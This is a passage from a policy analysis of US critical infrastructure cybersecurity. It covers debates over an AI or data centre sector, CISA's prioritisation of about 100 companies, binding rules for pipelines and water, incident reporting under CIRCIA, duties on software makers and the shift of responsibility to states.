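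Montgomery replies that the existing sectors have not kept up. Data centres and cloud services fall partly under information technology and partly under communications, and the latest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015. CISA gave auditors a new plan in September 2025 but does not appear to have put it online. A joint task force on the two sectors' supply chains expired in January 2026 and, as of April, was still waiting for DHS to act.

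These are serious failings, but they are poor evidence for a new sector. CISA leads both information technology and communications, so the gap Montgomery describes lies within one agency, which could publish the plan and revive the task force on its own. CISA is also the answer, for most purposes, to Ogles's question about who is in charge. This argument is weaker where data centres depend on water and power, because other agencies lead those sectors. For that problem, the American Security Project proposes a permanent body in which the lead agencies would map the dependencies between their sectors and run joint exercises. The agencies could set it up by agreement, with or without a seventeenth sector.

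There is still some case for treating data centres separately within the information technology sector. The sector covers everything from laptop makers to website hosts, and data centre operators have physical concerns, such as cooling, transformers and drones, that most software companies do not share. A subsector would meet the need for separate treatment, as it did for elections, and an industry council under ANCHOR-CI might too.

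### The fight over who would lead

Hayden predicted a turf war over AI like the one that held up the designation of space as a sector. He had good reason, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have both taken prominent roles in the Trump administration's AI policy. Commerce includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote *The Invisible Backbone*, told CyberScoop that CISA was the best choice to lead an AI sector because it already coordinates work across departments and leads eight sectors. The report formally recommends only "an AI-specific" lead agency. Past additions to the list support her choice. Critical manufacturing and elections both went to DHS with little dispute between departments, and making CISA responsible for AI would take little responsibility from other agencies, since it already leads the information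 technology sector.

However, the White House has been moving AI policy away from CISA. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the president's new group on AI did not include the agency. Experts told him that the omission could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators on AI security. Given that omission, the administration seems unlikely to put CISA in charge of a new sector. Another department might accept the role, but CISA would then have to give up some of the companies it is responsible for now, which would start the turf war Hayden expects.

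### Whether a seventeenth sector would work

Bob Kolasky, the former head of CISA's risk centre, believes the government will eventually designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data centre operators, as critical infrastructure. But he is sceptical of simply adding another sector and telling it to "function like the other 16", when those 16 work so unevenly.

Advocates can answer that AI would be one of the sectors that do well. The industry has few leading companies, and they have money, skilled security staff and a strong interest in protecting their models. On that view, an AI sector would resemble banking more than schools. The answer is convincing, but it means that the sector would do well largely because its members need the least help.

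A harder version of the objection comes from Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who told ClearanceJobs that "policymakers trade substance for ceremony" if agencies such as CISA lose capacity while data centres become more important. CISA has lost about a third of its staff, so the people assigned to a new sector would have to come from somewhere. If they came from the teams that help waterworks and hospitals, the government would move help away from the organisations that AI has made easier to attack and towards companies that can afford their own defences. A new sector avoids that problem only if it comes with new money, and both groups of advocates ask for more federal capacity.

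### CISA, the White House and Congress

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, accepts part of the advocates' case. "The things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," he said at an airport security conference, naming data centres and communications infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He regards AI itself as a product of critical infrastructure. His view of which assets matter is fairly close to the American Security Project's and further from that of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would also list AI models.

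He does not want more sectors to follow from it. Andersen prefers to identify "crown jewels", the specific systems whose loss would do most harm, and CISA's talks with about 100 companies put that preference into practice. In March he also said that working relationships, more than formal designations, should decide which agency deals with a sector, CyberScoop reported. That would make a lead agency, the advocates' main prize, worth less. His view may not outlast his time in charge. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir, to lead CISA, and the Senate scheduled his confirmation hearing for 19 November, according to McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*

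The White House has concentrated on using AI to defend the existing sectors. In September, Starks (2026) reported in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had described plans to integrate AI into critical infrastructure and urged chief executives to monitor their AI agents there. If operators follow these plans, they will depend more on a few AI suppliers, which strengthens the argument that the suppliers are critical.

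The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8711* (2026), the closest Congress has come to acting on data centres, would require a strategy for defending them and protecting the communities around them, but would not designate them. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it a week after the April hearing. Some of his constituents live within 100 feet of a data centre, according to his office's *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (2026). The American Security Project also recommends H.R. 5927, which would extend the Defense Production Act to selected AI infrastructure projects, as an alternative to amending NSM-22. But faster access to power and equipment is no substitute for a lead agency and a council.

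By early December 2026, neither Trump nor Congress had added AI or data centres to the list of critical infrastructure sectors. DHS's five-yearly evaluation, now due, gives advocates their clearest opportunity. If DHS recommended a new sector, Trump would have to explain himself to Congress if he ignored the recommendation.

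## The case for concentrating on the most important organisations

Andersen's preference for "crown jewels" reflects an old view in Washington that the American list is already too long. The government has few advisers and little money for this work. If it spreads them across 16 sectors, a company whose failure would cut off fuel to several states gets much the same help as one whose failure would have little effect. On this view, officials should name the few organisations that matter most and start with them.

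Colonial Pipeline is a good example of an especially important organisation. In May 2021 criminals broke into the company's business computers, and it shut its pipeline for several days while it worked out how far the intruders had got. Petrol ran short across much of the southeastern United States. The same break-in at many other energy companies could have caused no trouble beyond their own customers.

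### Too few advisers

In fiscal year 2020, CISA had around 67 cybersecurity advisers for the whole country, according to GAO. If each had visited one organisation a week, they would have reached about 3,400 in a year. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so visiting those alone would have taken about fifteen years.

CISA grew after 2020, then lost staff in the cuts of Trump's second term. Homeland Security Secretary Mullin promised in June 2026 to refill about 600 jobs, and by September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, 2026). Those who want more sectors designated as critical can reply that Congress chose this shortage and could end it. But even a CISA several times larger could not visit every waterworks regularly, so officials would still have to decide whom to help first.

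### Lists of places

The federal government has been trying to decide which facilities are most critical for more than twenty years. In February 2003 the Bush administration told DHS to develop a uniform method for identifying critical facilities and to build a database of them. DHS asked the states for nominations without standardising how they should answer, and the National Asset Database grew to more than 77,000 entries, including petting zoos. The department's inspector general also found no assurance that the database included the truly critical assets, according to the Congressional Research Service.

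The classified list that Congress required in 2007 was much shorter. An asset reached its top tier only if its loss would meet the thresholds for at least two of four kinds of harm: deaths, economic loss, mass evacuation and damage to national security. DHS does not publish the thresholds, but it compares the loss of a top-tier asset to Hurricane Katrina or the attacks of September 2001. Economic loss alone, however large, was not enough. A data centre whose failure stopped payments for a week without causing deaths or mass evacuation would have reached the top tier only if the failure also met the national security threshold.

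Nine of the 12 CISA officials and all 10 infrastructure representatives GAO interviewed for its 2022 report questioned the list's relevance and usefulness. The states had a financial reason to contribute, since the list helps decide who receives federal preparedness grants. Yet no more than 14 of the 56 states and territories submitted new or updated entries in any year between 2017 and 2021.

Water officials told GAO that the list had been no help in preparing for a major hurricane in 2017 because it ignored how sites depend on one another. It could include a large hospital but omit the water system without which the hospital would have to evacuate. DHS had faced a related problem in 2008, when Hurricanes Gustav and Ike damaged a group of refineries and caused a national shortage of some petrochemicals. It responded by letting states nominate clusters, or groups of sites that a single event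 could disable together. This works for storms, which hit sites near one another, but it is much harder for a software flaw, because the software's users may be anywhere.

### Lists of companies and functions

Obama ordered a list for cyberattacks alone in Executive Order 13636, which he signed in February 2013 on the same day as PPD-21. DHS had to identify the infrastructure where a cyber incident could reasonably cause catastrophic regional or national harm. It drew up the list with the lead agencies, told the companies in confidence that they were on it, and let them ask for reconsideration. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to find out what more they could offer these companies. The list was better suited to its purpose than the one that relied on nominations from the states, but Obama had barred DHS from naming commercial information technology products or consumer information technology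 services, so DHS could not list a program even if half the companies used it.

In 2019 CISA published a list of 55 national critical functions, based on what the country needs done. It grouped them into four categories: connect (9), distribute (9), manage (24) and supply (13). It then began to break each function down, for example from "supply water" to public water systems, and then to treatment plants and other assets. Officials could use such a map to trace how one company's failure affects several functions, which GAO illustrated with Colonial Pipeline. CISA also used the framework to study how the Covid-19 pandemic affected infrastructure.

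CISA's framework of critical functions did not catch on well outside the agency. Most of the officials and operators GAO interviewed had little involvement with the functions, did not know of them or did not understand their aims. They could not tell where their own organisations fitted or what they should do differently. CISA answered that the framework was for analysts of national risk and that local operators were the least likely to know it, which is a reasonable but incomplete answer. The government still needs to know which companies to contact and which should take measures such as installing backup generators. That requires turning each function into a list of companies, and CISA had no published plan for doing so.

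The idea of systemically important entities was meant to close that gap. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to devise a national cyber strategy, proposed giving the companies responsible for the most important systems the government's full support, including intelligence, in return for accepting stricter security requirements. John Katko, a Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill in 2021 that would have had CISA identify the companies, with the emphasis on benefits. The next year Jim Langevin, a Democrat who had served on the commission, got a version with duties attached into the House's annual defence bill. Banking associations lobbied against it because banks already answered to financial regulators, and negotiators dropped it from the final act.

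Biden therefore used a memorandum, which can order officials to list systemically important entities but cannot by itself impose duties on them. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024) covers the 16 sectors and minimum requirements but does not mention these entities. When CISA paused its work on NSM-22 in 2025, the companies still had neither the promised support nor statutory duties, and a new administration could start again with its own list.

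### How CISA chose about 100 companies

CISA's previous strategic plan, from 2023, took the opposite approach. Eric Goldstein, then the agency's head of cybersecurity, said the immediate priority would be "target rich and resource poor" organisations, according to CPO Magazine. The phrase fits small hospitals and school districts, which are easy to break into and have little money for security.

CISA published its new strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, on 26 October 2026. *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026) reports that the ten-page document largely reaffirms what the agency already does, but one objective is to strengthen the country's most important infrastructure. CISA will analyse infrastructure data to direct resources where they can have the greatest effect, according to *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (Pogorelec,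 2026). *CISA 2030 Sets Out 'Aggressive, Anticipatory' Cyber Defense Strategy* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agency will also use intelligence for this purpose, and that it has promised to explain within 180 days, by late April 2027, how it will carry out the strategy and measure the results.

CISA's new strategy mentions AI only briefly but gives third-party dependencies a good deal of attention (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). Andersen followed it with an internal memo on 2 November that told senior leaders to consider the agency's new priorities in every decision. These include understanding risky dependencies between different kinds of infrastructure and reducing systemic vulnerabilities (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*).

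On 17 November Andersen disclosed how CISA had applied this approach to individual companies. Starks reported that the selection began with vital functions, then drew on five to six years of intelligence about where hostile hackers had gained footholds or spent research money, and finally considered the chosen companies' own suppliers.

Suppose hackers working for a foreign government have broken into a large port's network, have shown no interest in the only maker of a scarce medicine, and often probe a clothing retailer. The port passes the first two steps and gets a call. The medicine maker passes only the first and has to wait. The retailer fails the first, so it is not considered further.

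This procedure is sounder than the earlier ones because nobody has to fill in a form and the supplier step addresses water officials' complaint about the hospital. The list also has a modest purpose. Andersen called the hundred or so companies an "initial workstream" from which CISA wants to learn what works, and he expects the conversations to differ greatly between companies.

The second step is the weak one because it relies on intelligence from the past five or six years, when breaking into a well-defended company took a skilled team and a lot of time. Attackers may have ignored the medicine maker only because breaking in was too much work, and AI reduces that work. The signs that Andersen described, footholds and research budgets, are also better for identifying the targets of foreign governments than those of criminals. The gang that attacked Colonial Pipeline wanted a ransom, and a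 filter based on foreign states' plans could miss the gang's next victim. After dealing with the initial group, CISA could reduce this risk by going back to the companies that passed only the first step.

### What CISA asks of them

The talks have included assessments under CI Fortify, an initiative that CISA announced on 5 May 2026 and opened to all infrastructure operators. CISA modelled the guidance on advice the Australian government published the year before. It asks operators to assume that a foreign conflict has made their internet, telephone and vendor connections unreliable, and that hackers already have some access to their operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as pumps and switches. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the assumption comes partly from Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that prepared to sabotage American infrastructure, perhaps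 during a war over Taiwan.

An operator prepares first for isolation, which means cutting its control systems off from outside companies and its own business network while still providing a basic service. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) describes the steps. The operator decides which customers cannot go without service, such as a military base, and the minimum they need. It lists the equipment needed to provide that minimum, including everything each device connects to. It then rewrites its plans so that staff can run the system safely for weeks or months without remote monitoring, cloud software or help from the manufacturer. It also finds another way to reach the federal agency responsible for its sector if normal communications fail.

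The next step is to prepare for recovery in case isolation fails and hackers damage the controls. Staff keep backups and up-to-date records of how the system is set up, and practise replacing equipment or running it by hand. They also look for hidden problems that could delay recovery, such as a replacement part that will not start until it has contacted the manufacturer's licensing server.

The attackers of Colonial Pipeline had entered its business network, and the company would have had less reason to stop the flow of fuel if it had already practised running its pipeline apart from that network. The advice fits some industries better than others. Andersen told reporters that electricity and transport companies can serve some customers ahead of others when capacity is short, but that water systems are not designed to do this.

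None of this is compulsory, but Crowell & Moring, a law firm that sells advice on the subject, expects regulators, insurers and courts to find it hard to ignore after an incident. CISA also wants equipment makers to remove technical and contractual barriers to isolation, though it cannot require them to.

This kind of preparation does not require predicting who will attack or how, which suits a time when AI is changing both. It also helps with failures that involve no attacker. In a speech on the day he disclosed the list, Andersen argued that alarm over the software flaws AI is finding may have overshadowed the need to withstand outages of all kinds. He said no cyberattack was tied to a recent halt to air traffic, as Starks reported in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (2026).

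### Many small losses and a few large ones

A list of a hundred companies has the obvious drawback of leaving out nearly everyone. Cheap AI-enabled attacks fall on small organisations as well as large ones, and no such list would contain a village waterworks or a rural clinic. CISA officials partly conceded this to GAO before AI had made much difference, saying that attacks on many organisations within a short period might together do nationally significant harm, even if no single victim met the thresholds for the classified list.

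Those who favour concentration can reply that the country can survive many small losses but not a few very large ones. If hackers shut down 200 waterworks serving 3,000 people each, 600,000 people lose their water, but lorries can supply a town of 3,000 and the neighbouring town can lend engineers. Shutting down a single utility that serves six million people affects ten times as many, and probably does much more than ten times the harm, because no neighbour has enough lorries. On this reasoning, an adviser who prevents one shutdown of that size does more good than colleagues who prevent dozens of small ones.

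The reply is right about scattered losses, but it is weaker if the 200 waterworks are in the same state and fail in the same week, because they would compete for the same lorries and engineers. An attacker once needed a large staff to run 200 intrusions at once. AI agents that can each handle an intrusion remove much of that need, so it is less safe to assume that small losses will stay scattered than it was when DHS devised its thresholds. The 2001 statute also raises a question of fairness, because its test is harm to the nation, which matters little to people who lose their water for a month, or lose a relative because the local clinic's systems were down.

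Concentrating on the most important organisations can partly address simultaneous attacks if the list includes suppliers that many operators share. Itron, whose technology serves water, gas and electricity operators in more than 100 countries, disclosed in 2026 that hackers had got into its internal systems. Helping one such company could protect more small utilities than CISA's advisers could visit in years, and officials might identify it in the third step of the selection. But that step starts from the large firms' suppliers, so it would miss a company that sells only to small waterworks. CISA would have to look for such a company separately, by asking which products the small operators have in common.

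Even a complete list of suppliers would not help a waterworks that had left a default password on its control panel. Many break-ins exploit this kind of neglect, and AI makes it easy to search thousands of places for it.

The two kinds of work also compete for staff. Large companies mainly need intelligence and a way to talk to their suppliers, which only a few officials can provide. But CISA's regional offices play a key part in the CI Fortify assessments and also advise small utilities and local governments. These offices lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations in the Trump administration's cuts. CISA has won approval to hire 329 people for critical vacancies, and the regional teams are a high priority. How it divides their time will show how far it has moved from its 2023 priorities. A small waterworks that supplies a military base may still get a visit because it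 is a critical supplier, but one that supplies only its own town probably will not.

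## The case for binding rules and shared defences

Lengthening the list of critical sectors, or drawing up a short list of vital companies, does little to fix a default password on a village waterworks' control panel. Some reformers therefore focus more on what the law requires of operators and on the state of the software that every sector buys. They want the law to set baseline requirements, meaning compulsory minimum security measures, and they want governments to help repair the software that all the sectors share.

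Biden accepted the first part of this argument in NSM-22. He wrote that voluntary approaches had "meaningfully mitigated risk over the past decade, but more must be done", and he ordered agencies with regulatory powers to set minimum requirements. He also told agencies to write security conditions into grants, loans and contracts. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research group in California, supported him. It conceded that federal rules do not suit every situation, but argued that functions essential to national security, the economy or public health warrant them.

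A president cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld, so the order's force depended on existing statutes. Freshfields' *New Federal Policy Creates Path Forward for Mandatory Requirements* (2024) notes that DHS, which leads eight sectors, would need to work with other regulators to impose mandatory requirements in them. The agencies responsible for pipelines and drinking water had already found how much their powers differed.

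### Pipelines before and after Colonial

Clinton's first list of critical infrastructure, in 1996, included oil and gas. In 2007 Congress authorised the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to regulate pipeline security. TSA relied on voluntary guidelines for the next 14 years, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. The guidelines left each operator to identify its critical facilities. GAO found in 2018 that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 pipeline systems TSA ranked as highest risk had identified none. TSA could do little checking because its pipeline security staff had fallen to one person in 2014.

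The May 2021 attack on Colonial, which shut 5,500 miles of pipeline, prompted TSA to change its approach, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*. Colonial's chief executive told the Senate that the criminals got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Press reports said the company had also put off a security review that TSA had offered it. The review was voluntary, so TSA could not require it.

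TSA issued its first binding order, *Enhancing Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021), three weeks after the attack. It applied only to operators that TSA had told were critical. They had to report incidents to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with the guidelines. A second directive in July required specific protective measures, and TSA has kept renewing both, according to a later notice in the Federal Register. TSA did this without any change to the 16 sectors, using a power available since 2007 and its own list of about 100 operators.

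Operators complained that parts of the July directive suited office computers better than pumps and valves. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the backlash forced TSA to loosen the rules. TSA (2022) announced a "performance-based" version, in which the agency sets the goal and each company proposes how to meet it in a plan that TSA must approve. Operators must identify their critical systems, separate their networks so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach another, control access, and watch continuously for intrusions, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary from a company that sells security for industrial equipment. TSA can inspect and test the results.

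These rules still rest on directives that expire unless TSA renews them. TSA (2024) proposed permanent requirements for pipelines and railways in November of that year, but the Congressional Research Service still described them as a proposal in June 2026. Meanwhile, TSA has asked in its *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* for approval to keep collecting the information it needs to enforce the directives.

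A serious attack does not always lead to binding orders. Telephone companies are also on the list, and in 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of the largest. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that a 1994 wiretapping law already obliged carriers to secure their networks, but withdrew the ruling that November. In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill under which officials and companies would write voluntary best practices together, as Starks (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*. The public notices petrol queues more readily than stolen call records, which may explain the difference better than any official judgement about which sector is more critical.

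### Water inspections

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has been the lead agency for water since 1998, but Congress has not given it power over cybersecurity as clear as TSA's power over pipelines. EPA tried to use the Safe Drinking Water Act instead. Under that act, states carry out a "sanitary survey" of each community water system, usually every three years, to inspect its source, treatment, pumps and storage. In March 2023 EPA told the states that these surveys must also cover cybersecurity wherever a system used computers to control its equipment. It reasoned that the rules already required inspectors to check equipment and operations, and computerised controls were part of both.

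Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued the next month, and two water utility associations joined them. They argued that EPA had created a new obligation without the public notice and comment that a new rule requires. A federal appeals court suspended the policy in July without deciding who was right, and EPA withdrew it in October.

Six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The device apparently still had its manufacturer's default password. Staff switched to manual operation and nobody lost their water. The kind of survey EPA wanted could have caught the problem, since default passwords were on the agency's checklist. But on a three-year cycle, inspectors might well not have reached Aliquippa by then.

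The remaining duty, which dates from 2018, requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, write an emergency plan and certify to EPA every five years that they have done so. More than 80 per cent of community water systems are too small to be covered. Even larger systems often fail to comply. EPA said in May 2024 that over 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September had violated basic requirements, and that some had not changed default passwords.

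The utilities' associations are open to some regulation. The American Water Works Association has asked Congress for an independent body that would write cybersecurity standards for EPA to approve. Congress set up a similar system for electricity after the 2003 blackout. An industry body drafts compulsory standards, a federal commission approves them, and companies that break them can be fined. Engineers who know the equipment help write the rules, and the rules have the basis in statute that EPA's policy lacked. The drawback is that the industry also influences how strict the rules are.

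### Who would have to report an attack

Congress created the broadest of the American duties in March 2022, when it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Officials had relied on victims to volunteer information, and concern about that grew after the attacks on Colonial and on SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers used to reach its customers, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The act requires a covered organisation to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

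Congress left CISA to decide which organisations in the 16 sectors to cover. Under the rule CISA proposed in April 2024, an organisation in any of the sectors would have to report if it was larger than the federal limit for a small business in its industry. Smaller organisations would have to report if they met criteria written for their sector. Those criteria would bring in hospitals with at least 100 beds, water systems serving more than 3,300 people, school districts with at least 1,000 students, and makers of software that the government classes as critical. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations.

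CISA's proposed reporting rule would cover quite different organisations from Europe's NIS2. NIS2 covers a frozen-meal company with 60 staff, but the US rule would exempt it because it is a small business and CISA proposed no special criteria for food. A waterworks with 30 staff, which NIS2 normally leaves out, would probably have to report in the United States, since it is likely to serve more than 3,300 people.

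CIRCIA requires organisations to report attacks but not to prevent them. Congress set no fine for failing to report, though CISA can issue a subpoena and refer the case to the Justice Department. Regulators cannot punish an organisation based solely on its report. That should make companies more willing to report frankly, which helps CISA warn other potential targets. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, has said that an attack detected by one organisation helps protect others.

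Incident reporting is one area where designation carries legal weight, because an organisation outside the 16 sectors has no duty to report under CIRCIA. But adding a sector might not be enough to extend that duty. Congress defined the sectors in CIRCIA by reference to PPD-21, the directive that NSM-22 replaced, so lawyers could argue over whether the duty covers a seventeenth sector.

CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and then aimed for September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). There was no sign of a final rule by early December, more than four and a half years after Congress passed the act. Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower scope, and the final version may exempt some of the 316,000.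 Until it takes effect, federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, as must pipeline operators under TSA's directives, but reporting is voluntary for most other organisations. CISA made its reporting form more detailed on 9 November.

### Duties on software makers

The rules for pipelines, water and reporting all apply to the operator, who is usually the victim of an attack. But thousands of operators run the same software, and only its maker can fix some of its flaws.

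The European Union has gone furthest in putting duties on manufacturers. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers almost any product sold in the EU that contains software, from baby monitors to industrial controllers, whoever buys it. Manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide free security updates for as long as they expect customers to use the product, normally at least five years. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. The act set the reporting duty to start on 11 September 2026 and the other duties on 11 December 2027. It applies directly in member states, so national parliaments cannot delay it as they delayed NIS2.

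CircleID's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Costs and Economic Impact* cites outside estimates of substantial compliance costs and questions whether the requirements are proportionate. Manufacturers will pass some of the cost on to customers, including small utilities. But it is cheaper for one manufacturer to remove a default password than for 10,000 waterworks each to find it. The age of industrial equipment is a more serious limitation, because most of the Act's duties apply only to products that reach the market after December 2027, and a waterworks may keep a controller for twenty years.

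The United States has nothing comparable. Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making software companies liable for carelessly made products, but Congress did not act on it. Washington has instead used its power as a customer. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes rules nearing completion in October that will require government contractors with certain sensitive information to meet federal security standards and report breaches within 72 hours. The rules apply based on what a company sells to the government and the data it holds, regardless of its sector. The obvious gap is companies that sell mainly to towns and hospitals.

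### Software that nobody sells

Much shared software has no manufacturer to regulate. Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change, and volunteers maintain much of it. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a small logging tool that a few volunteers maintained and that companies had built into a huge number of products. In 2024 an attacker inserted a back door into XZ Utils, a compression tool, after spending about two years gaining its maintainer's trust. A Microsoft engineer found the back door because logins on his machine were taking half a second too long.

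Legal duties on volunteers who maintain shared code would do harm, because a volunteer who faced a fine would stop. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act therefore exempts people who publish code without commercial purpose, and puts only light duties, with no fines, on the foundations that support them. Maintainers need money and time, and they need more of both now that AI finds flaws faster than they can check the reports. Since 2022, Germany has paid for work on shared code, including Log4j, through what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency.

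No version of the sector list can cover such people. Log4j might pass the 2001 test of consequences, but it has no owner who could join a coordinating council.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The Trump administration has focused on finding flaws and sharing information about them faster. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump established a central channel for infrastructure operators, the government and the leading AI companies to fix flaws together before attackers use them. The White House launched the resulting clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to S&P Global (2026). It draws on advanced AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos and is meant to tell defenders in government and industry which flaws to fix first and how.

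A clearinghouse makes sense because one flaw can affect every sector at once, and finding it does little good until the people running the software know about it. Gold Eagle's weakness is that its recommendations are not binding, and a rural utility with one technician may take months to install a fix. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by towns and other local bodies, told S&P Global that the industry and the government must be able to produce and carry out fixes as fast as AI finds the flaws.

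Trump's order deals with this partly by telling agencies to help operators, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain AI-enabled security tools. Coe's association also runs a programme, funded by the Energy Department, that assesses its members' defences. It extended the June application deadline by a month so that more could take part. Programmes like this reach the utilities that apply, which are probably not the ones most in need of help.

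### The 2015 information-sharing law

Companies also warn each other directly under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A company that shares technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address the hackers used, cannot be sued for doing so and does not break antitrust law by telling a competitor. Officials cannot release the information under the Freedom of Information Act. In return, the company must remove personal information unrelated to the threat before sharing.

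Any company can rely on these protections, whether or not it belongs to a listed sector. They cover technical signs of an attack, but would not obviously cover an executive who tells a council that his company ignored a warning for two years.

The act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it about six weeks later and has since kept it in force with short extensions. The latest, part of a stopgap spending bill, runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the act until 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech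 (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

Sharing remains legal after a lapse, but a cautious company will ask its lawyers before sending a warning. A warning delayed three days by legal review is of little use when AI agents can attack hundreds of organisations in an afternoon. A long renewal would cost the least of all the measures here.

### What binding rules cost

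Small operators have the best case against compulsory measures. PolicyRisk (2026), a site that summarises federal notices, puts the paperwork for TSA's pipeline requirements at 80,231 hours a year for 100 operators. That is about 800 hours each, or twenty weeks of one person's time. A large pipeline company can absorb that, but a waterworks with three employees cannot. Free help is also shrinking. Alger reports in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that CISA will roll back services that support critical infrastructure.

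Supporters of rules usually reply that small operators can have lighter duties or none. CIRCIA and the 2018 water law both work this way, but this approach leaves out the small operators that attackers can now reach because attacks have become cheaper. A better reply is to require only a few basic measures of every operator. Changing default passwords, taking control panels off the open internet and requiring a second proof of identity for remote access would take a small utility days rather than months. The last of these might have kept the attackers out of Colonial. Anything more expensive should come with a grant, as Biden envisaged in NSM-22.

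Most complaints about overlapping rules come from larger companies. The Congressional Research Service counted three cybersecurity rules under way at DHS alone, from the Coast Guard, TSA and CISA, each with its own definitions and deadlines. A utility may have to report a single incident to several federal agencies, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultant Ampyx Cyber. The people who write these reports are often also trying to get the intruders out.

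Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Congress also provided that a company need not report to CISA if it has already given another agency similar information within a similar time, as long as CISA has signed an agreement with that agency. The amount of duplicate reporting that remains will depend on how many agreements CISA can get, so duplication is an objection to careless drafting more than to the reporting duty itself.

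The third complaint is that companies learn to satisfy inspectors rather than stop attackers. Thomas Farmer of the Association of American Railroads told a House committee in November 2021 that binding directives for railways were unnecessary and that TSA had not answered the industry's detailed proposal, according to Progressive Railroading's *TSA's new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR's Farmer tells Congress*. AI makes this worry more pressing because good practice now changes quickly. In September 2026 the FBI urged organisations to replace quarterly software updates with continuous ones that fix the riskiest flaws first, as Starks (2026) reported in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*. A regulator who required quarterly updates a few years ago would now be enforcing bad advice, though continuous updating also carries the risk that a faulty patch causes an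 outage.

TSA responded by no longer prescribing methods, and a company can now propose a new plan when its old one no longer fits the threat. This works only if the agency has inspectors who can tell whether a plan is sound or only well written. People with those skills are as scarce as CISA's advisers and are often the same people.

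## The case for leaving protection to states and operators

The Trump administration and some of the country's largest companies would leave more of the protection of critical infrastructure to states, towns and the firms that own the equipment. People who want binding rules, a short list of vital companies or a seventeenth sector all assume that the federal government should organise that protection.

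### Executive Order 14239

Trump set out this policy in Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, which the White House released on 19 March 2025. He declared that state and local governments and individuals should "play a more active and significant role in national resilience and preparedness" because they understand citizens' needs better, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*. The Congressional Research Service reports that days earlier, in the directives that ended CIPAC, DHS had also told federal bodies to hand most of their work on infrastructure risk to the states.

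Trump also wanted federal planners to move from an "all-hazards" approach to a "risk-informed" one. Under an all-hazards approach, officials write general plans, such as how to restore power or reach hospitals, that should work in any emergency. Obama built PPD-21 around this idea in 2013, calling for infrastructure that could "withstand and rapidly recover from all hazards". Under a risk-informed approach, officials estimate how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do, then spend the most on the most serious. That should waste less money, but it depends on good estimates, and AI is changing the likelihood of cyberattacks too quickly for officials to rely on past incidents.

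The order came with a series of deadlines:

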